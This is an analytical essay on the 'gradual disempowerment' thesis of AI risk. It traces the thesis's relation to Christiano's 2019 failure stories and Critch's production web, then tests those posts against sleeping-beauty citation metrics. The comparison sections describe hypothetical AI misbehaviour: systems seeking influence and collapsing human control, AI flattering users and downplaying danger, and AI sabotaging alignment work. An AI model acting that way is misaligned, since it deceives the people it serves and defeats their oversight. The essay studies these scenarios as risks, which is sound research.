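The idea spread quickly among people who already worked on AI safety. Fenwick's profile came out within about two months of the paper, and an audio version followed on 4 April 2025. The profile is explicitly exploratory and leaves open how likely the danger is and what anyone could do about it. In July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published an 11-page version as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. This put the thesis before a much larger group of researchers, though as an argument rather than an experimental result.

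Four of the paper's authors, listed by Schaeffer as Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, also organised a workshop on 14 July, during the conference. It was about what a stable civilisation might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A second took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, at the same time as another large machine learning conference. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists a talk on "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control" by Deger Turan, another of the paper's authors and the head of the forecasting site Metaculus. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists planned speakers, including Kasirzadeh, from DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities.

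The series continued with an event in Berkeley, which *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced for 23 and 24 May 2026. One of its themes was how political systems could adapt once they no longer needed humans. The organisers invited economists, political scientists and sociologists as well as computer scientists. But several organisers and speakers at these events had written the original paper, so the number of workshops exaggerates how many independent groups had taken up the subject.

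Courses have brought in some newcomers. Collins (2026) writes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that he became interested through discussions on an AGI strategy course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. He had often argued for giving more decisions to machines, because research since the 1950s has shown that statistical formulas can predict some things better than experts. He still thinks so, but he now worries about where a long series of such decisions could lead.

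Funding is harder to trace. The Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the first workshop, according to its *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Fenwick's profile names four organisations where people might be able to research the problem: Kulveit's group, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The list shows which organisations are interested, but not how much anyone has spent on the problem.

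Several follow-up papers try to reduce the broad thesis to something researchers can measure. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (November 2025) reported simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person in a small grid world while somebody else shares the space. The bystander lost power most often, in 96% of settings, when a capable assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The lowest figure was 27%, when the assistant tried to keep the user's options open instead. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. The assistants were serving their users, so the simulations are a small example of harm that single-single alignment doesn't prevent. They fall far short of showing how a civilisation could be lost, and a real bystander, unlike the simulated one, could complain or call the police.

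*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for warning signs in how people use chatbots. The study calls people "situationally disempowered" if a conversation distorts their picture of reality, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Following a chatbot's advice doesn't count by itself, since the advice may be good. The connection to the larger thesis is indirect. If teams of people and AI systems outcompeted people working alone, even though the teams' work no longer reflected human values, that work could come to dominate the economy and culture. Kulveit's version of disempowerment is more permanent and more rooted in institutions than anything that happens in one conversation.

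Others have applied the thesis to particular institutions. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is about governments that concentrate on conspicuous problems and neglect more important ones. Sahoo argues that the problem goes beyond inattention, because once AI quickly allocates resources to whatever is conspicuous, human deliberation looks too slow and institutions have a reason to remove it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) discussed the loss of human control over armed forces and concluded that researchers still lacked a formal framework that clearly defined gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much control people are losing. He has also mentioned plans for language models trained only on text from before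 a certain date, such as 1950, so that researchers can test forecasts against what happened next.

The literature is still fairly small. An undated entry on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 49 citations for the 2025 paper. The true figure is probably higher, since new work was still appearing in August 2026, but some citations may be passing mentions. Fewer papers develop the idea in detail, and they don't yet share a definition or a way of measuring it.

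News coverage for a general audience came later. On 19 October 2026, about 21 months after the paper, CBS News published an article by Shaun Raviv headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

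## Is gradual disempowerment the same idea as the 2019 story?

The 2019 story can count as recognised late only if people eventually recognised the same idea. Christiano's 2019 post and the 2025 thesis are similar enough for readers to pair them, but they differ on a basic point. Christiano described what might happen if AI systems don't try to do what people want, while Kulveit and his co-authors describe something that might happen even if they do.

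### Four accounts compared

| Account | Does intent alignment fail? | What drives the loss? | Do AI systems seek power? | How does it end? | What would prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I (2019) | Yes | AI pursues what people can measure | Readers disagreed; Christiano later said yes for the catastrophic versions | People can no longer steer society | AI that tries to do what people want |
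| Part II (2019) | Yes | Training favours systems that seek influence | Yes | Many systems fail together in a crisis, and people can't regain control | Intent alignment, or a reliable way to suppress influence-seeking |
| Production web (2021) | Slightly, in Critch's view; clearly, in Christiano's | Firms compete to produce more | Not as a deliberate aim, though the firms defend their factories | Firms use up what humans need to live | Different conditions of competition, plus better-aligned AI |
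| 2025 thesis | Not necessarily | Institutions stop needing people | Not necessarily | People lose their influence for good and may die out | Protection of human influence, and "ecosystem alignment" |

The two ideas differ in whether AI has to be misaligned. If every AI system faithfully did what its user wanted, and AI did all the work, neither part of Christiano's story could start. The 2025 process could, because governments and firms would no longer need anyone's labour or taxes. If instead the law kept everybody in a job that institutions couldn't do without, while badly aligned systems pursued better crime figures and satisfaction scores, Part I could happen. The main cause in the 2025 thesis would be missing, although AI could still make institutions worse by pursuing what they already reward.

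Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has compared the first world to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Human representatives sincerely work for the monkeys, though not every monkey has equal access to one. Other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't always make wealth as freely as everyone else, so they become a small and weak constituency. The city keeps bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them.

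None of the representatives betrays a monkey, so this failure differs from the one Christiano describes. But the analogy only works if some people in the city aren't working for the monkeys. If those people stand for AI systems that serve no human, Christiano could say they are the misaligned systems in his own story. The analogy supports the 2025 thesis if they instead stand for systems that loyally serve a company or a ministry, because the problem is then the institutions' goals.

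Duvenaud wasn't certain that loyal representatives would fail. He thought it depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. For example, if small states were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might help negotiate an end to it. But the diplomats might also compete to make binding threats first, or the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power later.

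The production web is the earlier story closest to gradual disempowerment on both cause and remedy. Critch, like Kulveit's group, thought that competition could ruin people even if their AI served them fairly well, and that fixing one system at a time would not be enough. His story is mostly about firms, however, while the 2025 paper gives culture and the state equal weight. The paper also explains that institutions have served people until now because they needed people to function. The closest earlier work on that point is the 2020 report by Critch and David Krueger, which describes a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction. Krueger also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

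### When alignment half succeeds

Some critics think the 2025 thesis is convincing only when it resembles Christiano's. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, argues that the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in charge.

According to the notes, people will own the capital by default, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If the systems do earn wages, competition among easily made copies may push those wages down to the bare cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people might still end up with very little, but other people would gain what they lost. The notes contain the same prediction Greenblatt makes, that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies will ask truthful systems for advice and avoid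 the worst outcomes. The notes rate everyone losing power despite solved alignment as about a tenth as likely as extreme human power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a third possibility more seriously, that AI systems might be aligned well enough not to seek power but not well enough to represent people faithfully. It likens this to Christiano's "going out with a whimper", perhaps with somewhat better alignment than he assumed. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. A minority buys more truthful ones and invests carefully, but its share of the world shrinks, partly because such people are reluctant to start AI companies or deploy AI widely. Many people in this scenario could find out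 the truth but would rather not, whereas people in Part I of Christiano's story lose their way because they can't measure what they care about.

Carl Shulman's 2019 objection to Part I also applies to this version. Half-aligned AI may not last, because people would use it to work on alignment. If the systems could make some progress, each generation could help align the next. The story would become one about power-seeking if they were bad enough to sabotage the work instead. The notes allow for cases in between, such as people solving the technical problem and then choosing not to make their AI truthful. Since the same objection applies to both stories at the same point, they probably share a mechanism, at least when alignment is imperfect.

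Whether the two ideas are the same therefore depends partly on whether solving alignment would prevent everyone from losing power, which is unresolved. If it would, the part of the 2025 thesis that survives closely resembles Part I, but if it wouldn't, the thesis describes a separate danger. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the second view and predicts that gradual disempowerment will follow even after developers have aligned AI with its users.

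In the forum discussion, Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem" and agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient. He once summarised the paper as being about a long period of technological unemployment "without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation". The claim on the project's website is stronger. In October 2026 it still had in bold type that such alignment is not sufficient.

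Duvenaud also gave an example in which people can't agree on their intentions for an AI, whereas in Christiano's story they fail to get their intentions into the machine. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and officials argue over whether its written principles should favour world peace or the national interest. The AI ends up with a muddle of both, which rival factions keep trying to edit. It drifts into promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

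### What the 2025 paper takes from Christiano

Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to the two familiar scenarios of deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by misaligned AI. In support of their six core claims, they cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but not Christiano. They cite Russell even for the claim most like Part I, that AI may pursue harmful existing incentives more effectively than people do.

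Later in the paper, Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano for a point about human oversight in their discussion of the economy, and they summarise his 2019 post in a paragraph of their survey of related work. The same part of the survey quotes Critch and Russell's 2023 account of the production web. These ordinary scholarly acknowledgements show that Kulveit and colleagues saw a connection, but their main argument doesn't depend on the 2019 post.

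The paper's summary of Christiano was also faulty. When a reader objected to it under the paper's announcement on LessWrong, Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with the reader's own summary and promised to fix the paper's. In June 2025 the latest version of the full paper was still the one from 29 January, which contained the disputed sentence. Christiano's post is easy to misstate in one sentence because it rejects the stereotype of a sudden takeover but ends in a sudden collapse.

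Kulveit had known Christiano's post *What failure looks like* since its early days, so he didn't arrive at gradual disempowerment in ignorance of it. His comment under the post gave reasons for careful optimism, but allowed that sets of simple measures might stop representing human values as systems grew and evolved. That is the closest the comment comes to his later work. It doesn't mention institutions' dependence on workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and nothing in it suggests that he already had the idea of gradual disempowerment or that he found it in the post.

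### How the post became a precursor

Later readers drew the connection more firmly than the paper had. Collins calls the 2019 post a precursor and puts it first in his reading list, under the heading "The core thesis". *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, describing Christiano's whimper as a prediction about misaligned AI and crediting the 2025 paper with giving it "further grounding". But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger remains even when individual systems are aligned, so their evidence doesn't directly support a prediction about misaligned ones.

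Jedlička doesn't trace the idea back so far, and treats gradual scenarios as a "new class" that emerged recently. He contrasts them with a long line of works about rapid takeover, in which he includes Carlsmith's. This exaggerates the difference, since Carlsmith's argument didn't need AI to advance suddenly.

In his 1967 essay *On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory*, the sociologist Robert Merton called the determined search for foreshadowings of current ideas in older texts "adumbrationism". He distinguished degrees of likeness between earlier and later ideas. A rediscovery has the same substance as the earlier idea. An anticipation overlaps with the later idea, but its author doesn't draw the same implications from it. An adumbration only dimly resembles the later idea, and hardly anyone has worked out its implications. He complained that adumbrationists treat ideas with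 even the faintest resemblance as virtually identical.

This mistake is easy to make after reading the 2025 paper. A reader who goes back to the 2019 post can notice the companies that capture their regulators and the reforms that fail, but miss the condition that intent alignment has failed. Readers had begun to do this well before 2025. In 2022, the DeepMind reviewers chose to analyse Part I as many readers remembered it, without power-seeking. The version of Part I that people now call a precursor therefore comes partly from its readers.

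Still, the two accounts are alike in substance. Both describe a society that loses the ability to steer itself while it grows richer, with no moment at which everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. In both, a country that holds back falls behind its rivals, and the institutions that ought to correct the problem have become part of it. Early readers already saw that the 2019 post was about more than faulty machines. Commenting on *What failure looks like*, Zvi Mowshowitz extended its account of influence-seeking to culture, corporations and media, and wondered what people should do if the failure had already happened. Zack Davis, nominating the post for the Review, took Part I to be about the whole economy and how humane it would remain before it became competent enough to lock in its values. Kulveit and colleagues asked a similar question five years later.

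Christiano stayed focused on the alignment problem. In 2019 he told Wei Dai that mass persuasion and the locking in of flawed values were separate problems from the one in his post. Both would fit into the 2025 paper. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published that November, he was more worried about speed. He gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He still described the task as building a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it.

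Part I anticipates the 2025 thesis by Merton's standards. In both, people slowly lose the ability to steer society under competitive pressure, and reforms fail. But Part I gives a different cause, so the remedy is different too. Part II has much less in common with the thesis because it is about systems that seek influence, and it ends in a crash. The production web is a closer anticipation than either part, though Critch did not make the general claim that institutions serve people because they need them.

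The length of the supposed delay also depends on which earlier work is taken as the forerunner. Critch's production web appeared a little under four years before January 2025, and Christiano's post a little under six. If a looser likeness is enough, Scott Alexander's ascended economy appeared more than eight years before, and Bostrom's whimpers almost 23.

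## Do these stories behave like sleeping-beauty papers in science?

Whichever work counts as the forerunner, a gap of several years before the 2025 paper doesn't by itself mean that recognition came late, because people may have been reading and citing the earlier work all along. Researchers who study citations call a scientific paper a "sleeping beauty" if hardly anyone cites it for years and then many people suddenly do. The later paper that brings it to wide notice is its "prince". These researchers measure the delay from yearly citation counts, and the same calculation can be tried on links to a forum post.

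### How rare delayed recognition is

Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, collected examples of delayed recognition in the 1980s and suggested using citation data to find more. He eventually decided that they were rare. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) followed 450,000 papers from 1980 and looked for ones that had few citations in the first five years, then at least 50, or ten times the journal's long-run impact factor, in the next 15. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000.

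One of the 60 papers explained why gallium nitride, a semiconductor, gives off yellow light. Other researchers cited it only twice before 1992, but from 1996 it received 20 to 30 citations a year. But according to Glänzel and Garfield, nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

Anthony van Raan of Leiden University coined the term "sleeping beauty". He evaluated research for a living, and scientists kept telling him that their neglected papers were ahead of their time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose 1865 discoveries about heredity in plants took other scientists 34 years to catch up with. To find out how often such claims could be true, van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured three things:

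- **Depth of sleep.** A paper in deep sleep gets at most one citation a year on average. In a lighter sleep it gets between one and two.
- **Length of sleep.** Van Raan tried every period from five years to ten.
- **Intensity of awakening.** This is the number of citations in the four years after the sleep. The lowest class he counted was 21 to 30, or roughly six a year.

About a million papers came out in 1988. Of these, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then got more than 20 citations in the next four. Van Raan fitted an equation to all his results:

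number of sleeping beauties ∝ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of the sleep, c_s is the citation count during it, and c_w is the citation count during the awakening. The last exponent is so steep that, among papers that slept equally long and equally deeply, an awakening twice as intense is about 97 times as rare.

The most extreme case was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between types of particle. Nobody cited it for ten years, and then it received 64 citations in the next four. Its prince was Joseph Polchinski, who had rediscovered the phenomenon it described while working on something else. Romans had written the paper at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where a colleague of Polchinski's remembered it, and Polchinski cited it in 1995. Van Raan remarks that the whole field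 of supergravity was in a sense asleep in 1986.

His search deliberately excludes what he calls "Classics", papers that attract many citations soon after publication and then considerably more for a very long time.

### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan's limits are partly arbitrary. A paper that slept for ten years and then got 21 citations in four years is in his table, and a paper that got 20 is not. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided such limits with a single number, the beauty coefficient or B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in the year it came out to its citations in its best year. Then they add up how far the real citations fell short of that line in the years between:

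ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t / t_m

B = sum, from t = 0 to t = t_m, of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here t is the paper's age in years, and c_t is the number of citations it gets at that age, so c_0 is the number in its year of publication. Its yearly citations peak at age t_m, when it gets c_m. The straight line has height ℓ_t at age t. Dividing by max(1, c_t), the larger of 1 and c_t, makes a shortfall count for more in a year with few citations, and the 1 prevents division by zero. B is 0 by definition for a paper whose citations peak in its first year.

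The awakening year is the age at which the paper's citations are farthest from the line, measured at a right angle to it:

d_t = |(c_m − c_0) × t − t_m × c_t + t_m × c_0| / √((c_m − c_0)² + t_m²)

The denominator of this fraction is the same for every year of a paper's life, so the awakening year is the year with the biggest gap between the line and the paper's actual citations.

Three invented papers show how B behaves. Each reaches its peak of 12 citations in year 6.

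| Invented paper | Citations in years 0 to 6 | Total | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late burst | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Steady growth | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 42 | 0 |
| Early success | 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 60 | 0.3 |

For the late burst, the line rises by two a year. The paper falls short of it by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations in years 1 to 5, which makes 30, and the awakening year is year 5, the last quiet one. The steadily growing paper stays on its line throughout. The early success falls one citation short in years 3, 4 and 5, and the formula divides each of those shortfalls by a fairly large number:

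B = 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 ≈ 0.34

The paper with the fewest citations has by far the highest B, because B measures when citations came, not how much a paper matters.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers from every field of the natural and social sciences, and separately for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The highest B was 11,600, for a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on adsorption, the way molecules in a solution stick to a surface. Its awakening year is 2002. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, a source of the technique now called principal component analysis, has the same awakening year and a B of 3,978.

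A paper by a famous scientist can still sleep for decades. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gave an incomplete description of reality. Einstein was already the most famous physicist in the world, but the paper's awakening year is 1994 and its B is 2,258. Ke's team noticed that the top physics papers fell into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic had very similar citation histories. They suggest that a topic can be premature even when well-known scientists introduce it.

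No gap in the values of B separates ordinary papers from sleeping beauties. The top 1% begins at about 33, and the top 1,000 papers begin at about 318. The invented late burst would just miss the top 1%. Chance doesn't seem to explain the high values. When the team randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper be cited before it was published, no paper scored above 30. In the real data, a 1951 paper on magnetic materials scored 1,722.

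Ke and colleagues therefore concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional. They disagree with Glänzel and Garfield largely about which papers should count. Papers that wake as dramatically as Romans's are very rare, while milder delays shade into normal growth. B doesn't fully solve this problem because, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out, anyone using it to call a particular paper a sleeping beauty still has to choose a threshold.

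### What wakes a paper

Sleeping-beauty papers often start getting cited when people in another field find a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a paper on the friendships in a small club that split in two, and it got little attention for decades. In 2002 Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his friendship network to test a method for finding communities in graphs. The network became a standard benchmark in network science, a field that barely existed in 1977.

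The original author can also be the prince. Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index slept for almost 50 years and became popular around 2000. Ke and colleagues trace its popularity to Garfield's later articles on the same subject, which had been cited by influential papers on web search and the misuse of journal rankings.

The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports van Raan's finding that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics woke when a patent mentioned them. Connections between papers can also be recognized late. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* is about pairs of papers that authors begin to cite together only after a long delay. It identifies 1,196 such pairs, most of them in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, with values of B from 34 to 1,679. Each paper in a pair may have been well known long before anyone connected the two.

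Most neglected papers never become widely cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) covers 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) uses looser criteria and puts the chance that a little-cited paper becomes a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority stay unnoticed because they aren't interesting.

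### Counting links to the forum posts

These studies rely on databases of journal articles, which don't track citations to forum posts in the same way. No complete yearly count of scholarly citations seems to exist for either Christiano's 2019 post or Critch's production web. But GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the dated posts and comments that link to each one, including those on the Effective Altruism Forum. The latest entry under *What failure looks like* is from 27 June 2026, and the latest under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is from 10 August 2026.

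| Year | Links to the 2019 post | Links to the production-web post |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 (from 17 March) | |
| 2020 | 50 | |
| 2021 | 33 | 26 (from 31 March) |
| 2022 | 63 | 39 |
| 2023 | 45 | 38 |
| 2024 | 26 | 16 |
| 2025 | 31 | 13 |
| 2026 | 15 (to 27 June) | 4 (to 10 August) |
| Total | 298 | 136 |

The total for the 2019 post is about twice the number of posts that LessWrong lists as mentioning it, because the total also includes comments and counts a post twice if it appeared on two forums. The production-web column leaves out one older post, whose author later added a link.

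For the 2019 post, the best year is 2022, when the post was three years old, so t_m is 3. The straight line runs from 35 to 63 and passes through 44.3 in 2020 and 53.7 in 2021. The real figure was above the line in 2020 and below it in 2021:

B = (44.3 − 50)/50 + (53.7 − 33)/33 ≈ −0.11 + 0.63 ≈ 0.5

This is close to the invented early success and far from the late burst. The formula would put the "awakening" in 2021, but only because that was a slow year before a busy one. The production-web post had its best year when it was one year old, so there are only two points to compare. Both lie on the line, and B is exactly 0.

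The 2019 post also fails van Raan's criteria for a sleeping beauty. It received an average of 42 links a year from 2019 to 2024, while his limit for even a light sleep is two citations a year. A forum link is much easier to make than a journal citation, but if only one link in ten were as considered as a citation, that would still leave about four a year. The first links came almost immediately, including one in the *Alignment Newsletter* of 28 March 2019, eleven days after the post went up.

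Interest in both posts declined after 2022. Links to the 2019 post fell from 63 to 26 in two years, and links to Critch's post fell from 39 to 16. Such a decline is also ordinary for scientific papers. Citations had already dropped sharply from their peak for nearly 90% of the papers that Ke and colleagues examined.

### Allowing for a growing field

An old work can seem to awaken just because its field is growing, even if the share of papers that cite it stays constant. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in year 0 and doubles its output every year, and 1% of each year's papers cite the same old work. The yearly citations are then 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which gives a B of almost 15. Van Raan had to correct for this effect, because the number of publications in his database rose from 656,991 in 1980 to 1,046,839 in 2000.

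We can't correct the forum links exactly for the field's growth because there is no yearly count of AI safety writing to compare them with. But growth inflates later counts, and the later counts here are still lower. If the forums published more about AI in 2025 than in 2022, as they very probably did, links to the 2019 post fell even faster relative to the amount of AI writing than they did in number.

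The two posts peaked in the same year, when one was three years old and the other was one. That suggests a common cause, such as a busy year for AI discussion on the forums. Many of the links from 2022 and 2023 are in material for newcomers, including several threads where anyone could ask a basic question about AI safety. The peak probably reflects the number of new readers more than a change of opinion about either post.

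### Where the comparison breaks down

A link count is a cruder measure than a citation count. Journal articles are supposed to cite their sources, and editors and referees check that they do. On a forum, people can write about "going out with a whimper" without linking to anything, so the list misses some real influence. It also includes some trivial mentions, such as the links to both posts in the same LessWrong fundraising appeal. Van Raan excluded self-citations, which a list of forum links may well include. These faults would matter if the result were close, but the 2019 post would be a sleeping beauty only if almost all of its early links were trivial mentions or self-citations and the list had missed a large number of recent mentions.

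Links also don't show which half of Christiano's post drew interest, because someone may link to it only for the influence-seeking systems of Part II. But other evidence suggests that readers didn't overlook Part I for years. Researchers gave it about as much probability as Part II in the 2020 survey, and the first long dispute about Part I's meaning took place within two years.

Karma totals from two different dates can help show when a story gained votes, unlike a single total such as the 437 points that *What failure looks like* had in September 2025. Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, had 241 karma in April 2024 and 254 in August 2026. A few strong votes could account for that 13-point gain over 28 months, which include the whole rise of gradual disempowerment as a research topic.

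The most serious limitation is that the forum posts are only seven and five years old. Freundlich's paper took 96 years to wake, and many of the papers in Ke's study became influential more than 50 years after publication. The shortest sleep van Raan considered was five years, so the 2019 post has had time for a short sleep and an awakening, but the production web post has barely had time for the sleep.

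B could still change, since it depends on the year with the most links, which may be in the future. Suppose that links to the 2019 post continue at their present rate for the rest of 2026 and then jump to 200 in 2027, more than three times the old record. The line would run from 35 to 200, and every year from 2020 to 2026 would fall below it. B would still be only about 17, roughly half of what a paper needs to reach the top 1% in Ke's data, because the formula divides each year's shortfall by that year's link count, which ranges from 26 to 63. Readers noticed the post in its first year, so hardly anything that happens now could make it a strong sleeping beauty.

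### Was the 2025 paper a prince?

A prince cites the older work, and other people then start citing it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* did cite the 2019 post, though briefly and not in support of its main argument, and the post doesn't seem to have had an awakening afterward.

Links to the 2019 post rose from 26 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and continued at an annual rate of about 31 in the first half of 2026. With numbers this small, a rise of five is about what chance would produce. Since the start of 2025, only three of the links have come from texts with "Gradual Disempowerment" in the title or from comments under them. One of the three is a comment on the paper's own announcement, posted the same day or soon after. Three is a minimum, because other texts on the subject may have different titles, but if "Gradual Disempowerment" had sent many forum writers back to Christiano, there should be more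 signs of it.

The production web is an even better test. Its argument is closer to the 2025 thesis than Christiano's is, so readers looking for the roots of gradual disempowerment had more reason to turn to it. Links to it fell from 16 to 13 in 2025, and there were only four in the first seven months of 2026. It still gets occasional attention, including a link from *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post with 144 karma, but a few such links don't amount to an awakening.

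Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* describes what usually happens to a sleeping beauty. Somebody finds that an old paper is relevant to a current area of research, and if that area is active and important, many citations follow. Gradual disempowerment has become an active area, but the forum posts never saw a similar surge. Christiano's post could still have woken in journals, if most of the papers that cite Kulveit and colleagues also cite it. Somebody could check this by going through the reference lists. If most do cite both, that would be some evidence that Kulveit and colleagues' paper was the "prince" that drew attention to the post. It would not show that the post had been asleep, since formal papers had cited it from June 2019 onwards.

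Unlike Polchinski, the authors did not have to rediscover anything. Kulveit had commented early on the 2019 post, and the June 2022 forum post announcing his research group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, linked to it. The discussion had also begun to move in the paper's direction before the paper came out. Texts that link to the 2019 post include *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk (and alignment is not the solution)*, from February 2024, and *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, from 2 January 2025. The first had only 14 karma more than two years later, so this reply to Christiano may be a better candidate for a neglected forerunner than his own post.

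The study of paired papers suggests a weaker role for the 2025 paper, which may have drawn attention to the connection between Christiano's post and Critch's scenario by presenting them together as early accounts of a single danger. The reading list that calls the 2019 post a precursor came later, which gives this some support. The connection was not new, though, because DeepMind's researchers had put Part I and the production web in the same category in 2022. The 2025 paper gave the older stories a place in the history of a new subject, but it doesn't seem to have brought them many new readers.

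### Which label fits?

The 2019 post does not fit the sleeping-beauty pattern. Voters on its forum ranked it first within two years. It had no long period of neglect, no measurable awakening, and no "prince", the term for a later paper that draws attention to a neglected one.

"Classic" is a closer description, but only in the everyday sense of a text that newcomers still read. The post has received at least 26 links in every full year, and it has become teaching material. The curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, linked to it in October 2021, and both 2024 versions of a strategy curriculum from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, did too. A classic in van Raan's sense starts well and then keeps growing for a very long time, whereas links to this post peaked after three years and then fell by half.

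The best description is that readers admired the post early, but researchers used the idea late. Most of the later arguments don't depend on the post itself. The production web had a similar history on a smaller scale. It had 271 karma on Critch's profile page in May 2024, one point lower than a month earlier, so it wasn't attracting many new admirers even before the 2025 paper.

If there was a sleeping beauty here, it was the topic as a whole. Van Raan said the same of supergravity, and Ke's team found that neglected physics papers on the same topic tend to start gaining citations at around the same time. Research on gradual loss of control at least fits this pattern, with little published before 2025 and much more since. It would have been a light sleep, though, because people kept discussing the stories throughout. To measure it, researchers would have to agree on which papers belong to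 the topic and then count them by year.

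## Why did research on gradual failure grow years after the stories?

Christiano's first story appeared in 2019 and Critch's in 2021. Many researchers admired them, but few people studied gradual loss of control until 2025. The reasons for the initial lack of research may be unrelated to the reasons for its later growth. Seven explanations are plausible. Some concern what researchers believed, such as that ordinary alignment work would solve the problem. Others concern what researchers had to work with or how the field changed.

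### Where the effort went

In 2019 AI safety was a small field in which a few groups did much of the work, and very little of that work dealt with a society slowly losing control of itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent about $6 million that year, concentrated on the mathematics of agents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which spent about $2 million, mostly studied how a machine could learn what people want, for instance from the way they have arranged their surroundings. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute covered more ground, including technical standards for AI and how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides spend more.

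Priorities had changed by 2024, but gradual failure still wasn't prominent among them. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about governance research, mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network) and black-box evaluation (testing a model's behaviour from outside). Governance research could include gradual failure, but the main thing respondents wanted from governments was sensible AI regulation.

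*Have we already lost?* (2026) looks back at the plan that many people in AI safety were following in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise in advance to pause if their models became too dangerous.
2. Build AI systems that could double or triple research productivity, and align or control them well enough to use their work.
3. Turn that work into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

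People put a lot of effort into evaluations, practical alignment methods, interpretability, and Anthropic as a company. The third step got the least attention, and many hoped to "wing it". A commenter objected that only the people around the Constellation research centre in Berkeley had this plan, and that others were trying to keep other plans going. But the 2024 interviews point to much the same technical priorities.

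### What Duvenaud heard at the labs

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had good access to the people making such plans. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in August 2025, he had led a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment. Duvenaud said in the interview that his interest began partly with asking people at different labs how an aligned AGI built by a company would end up running a country. He expected the government to demand a version that never refused an order, and the company to have little choice but to comply.

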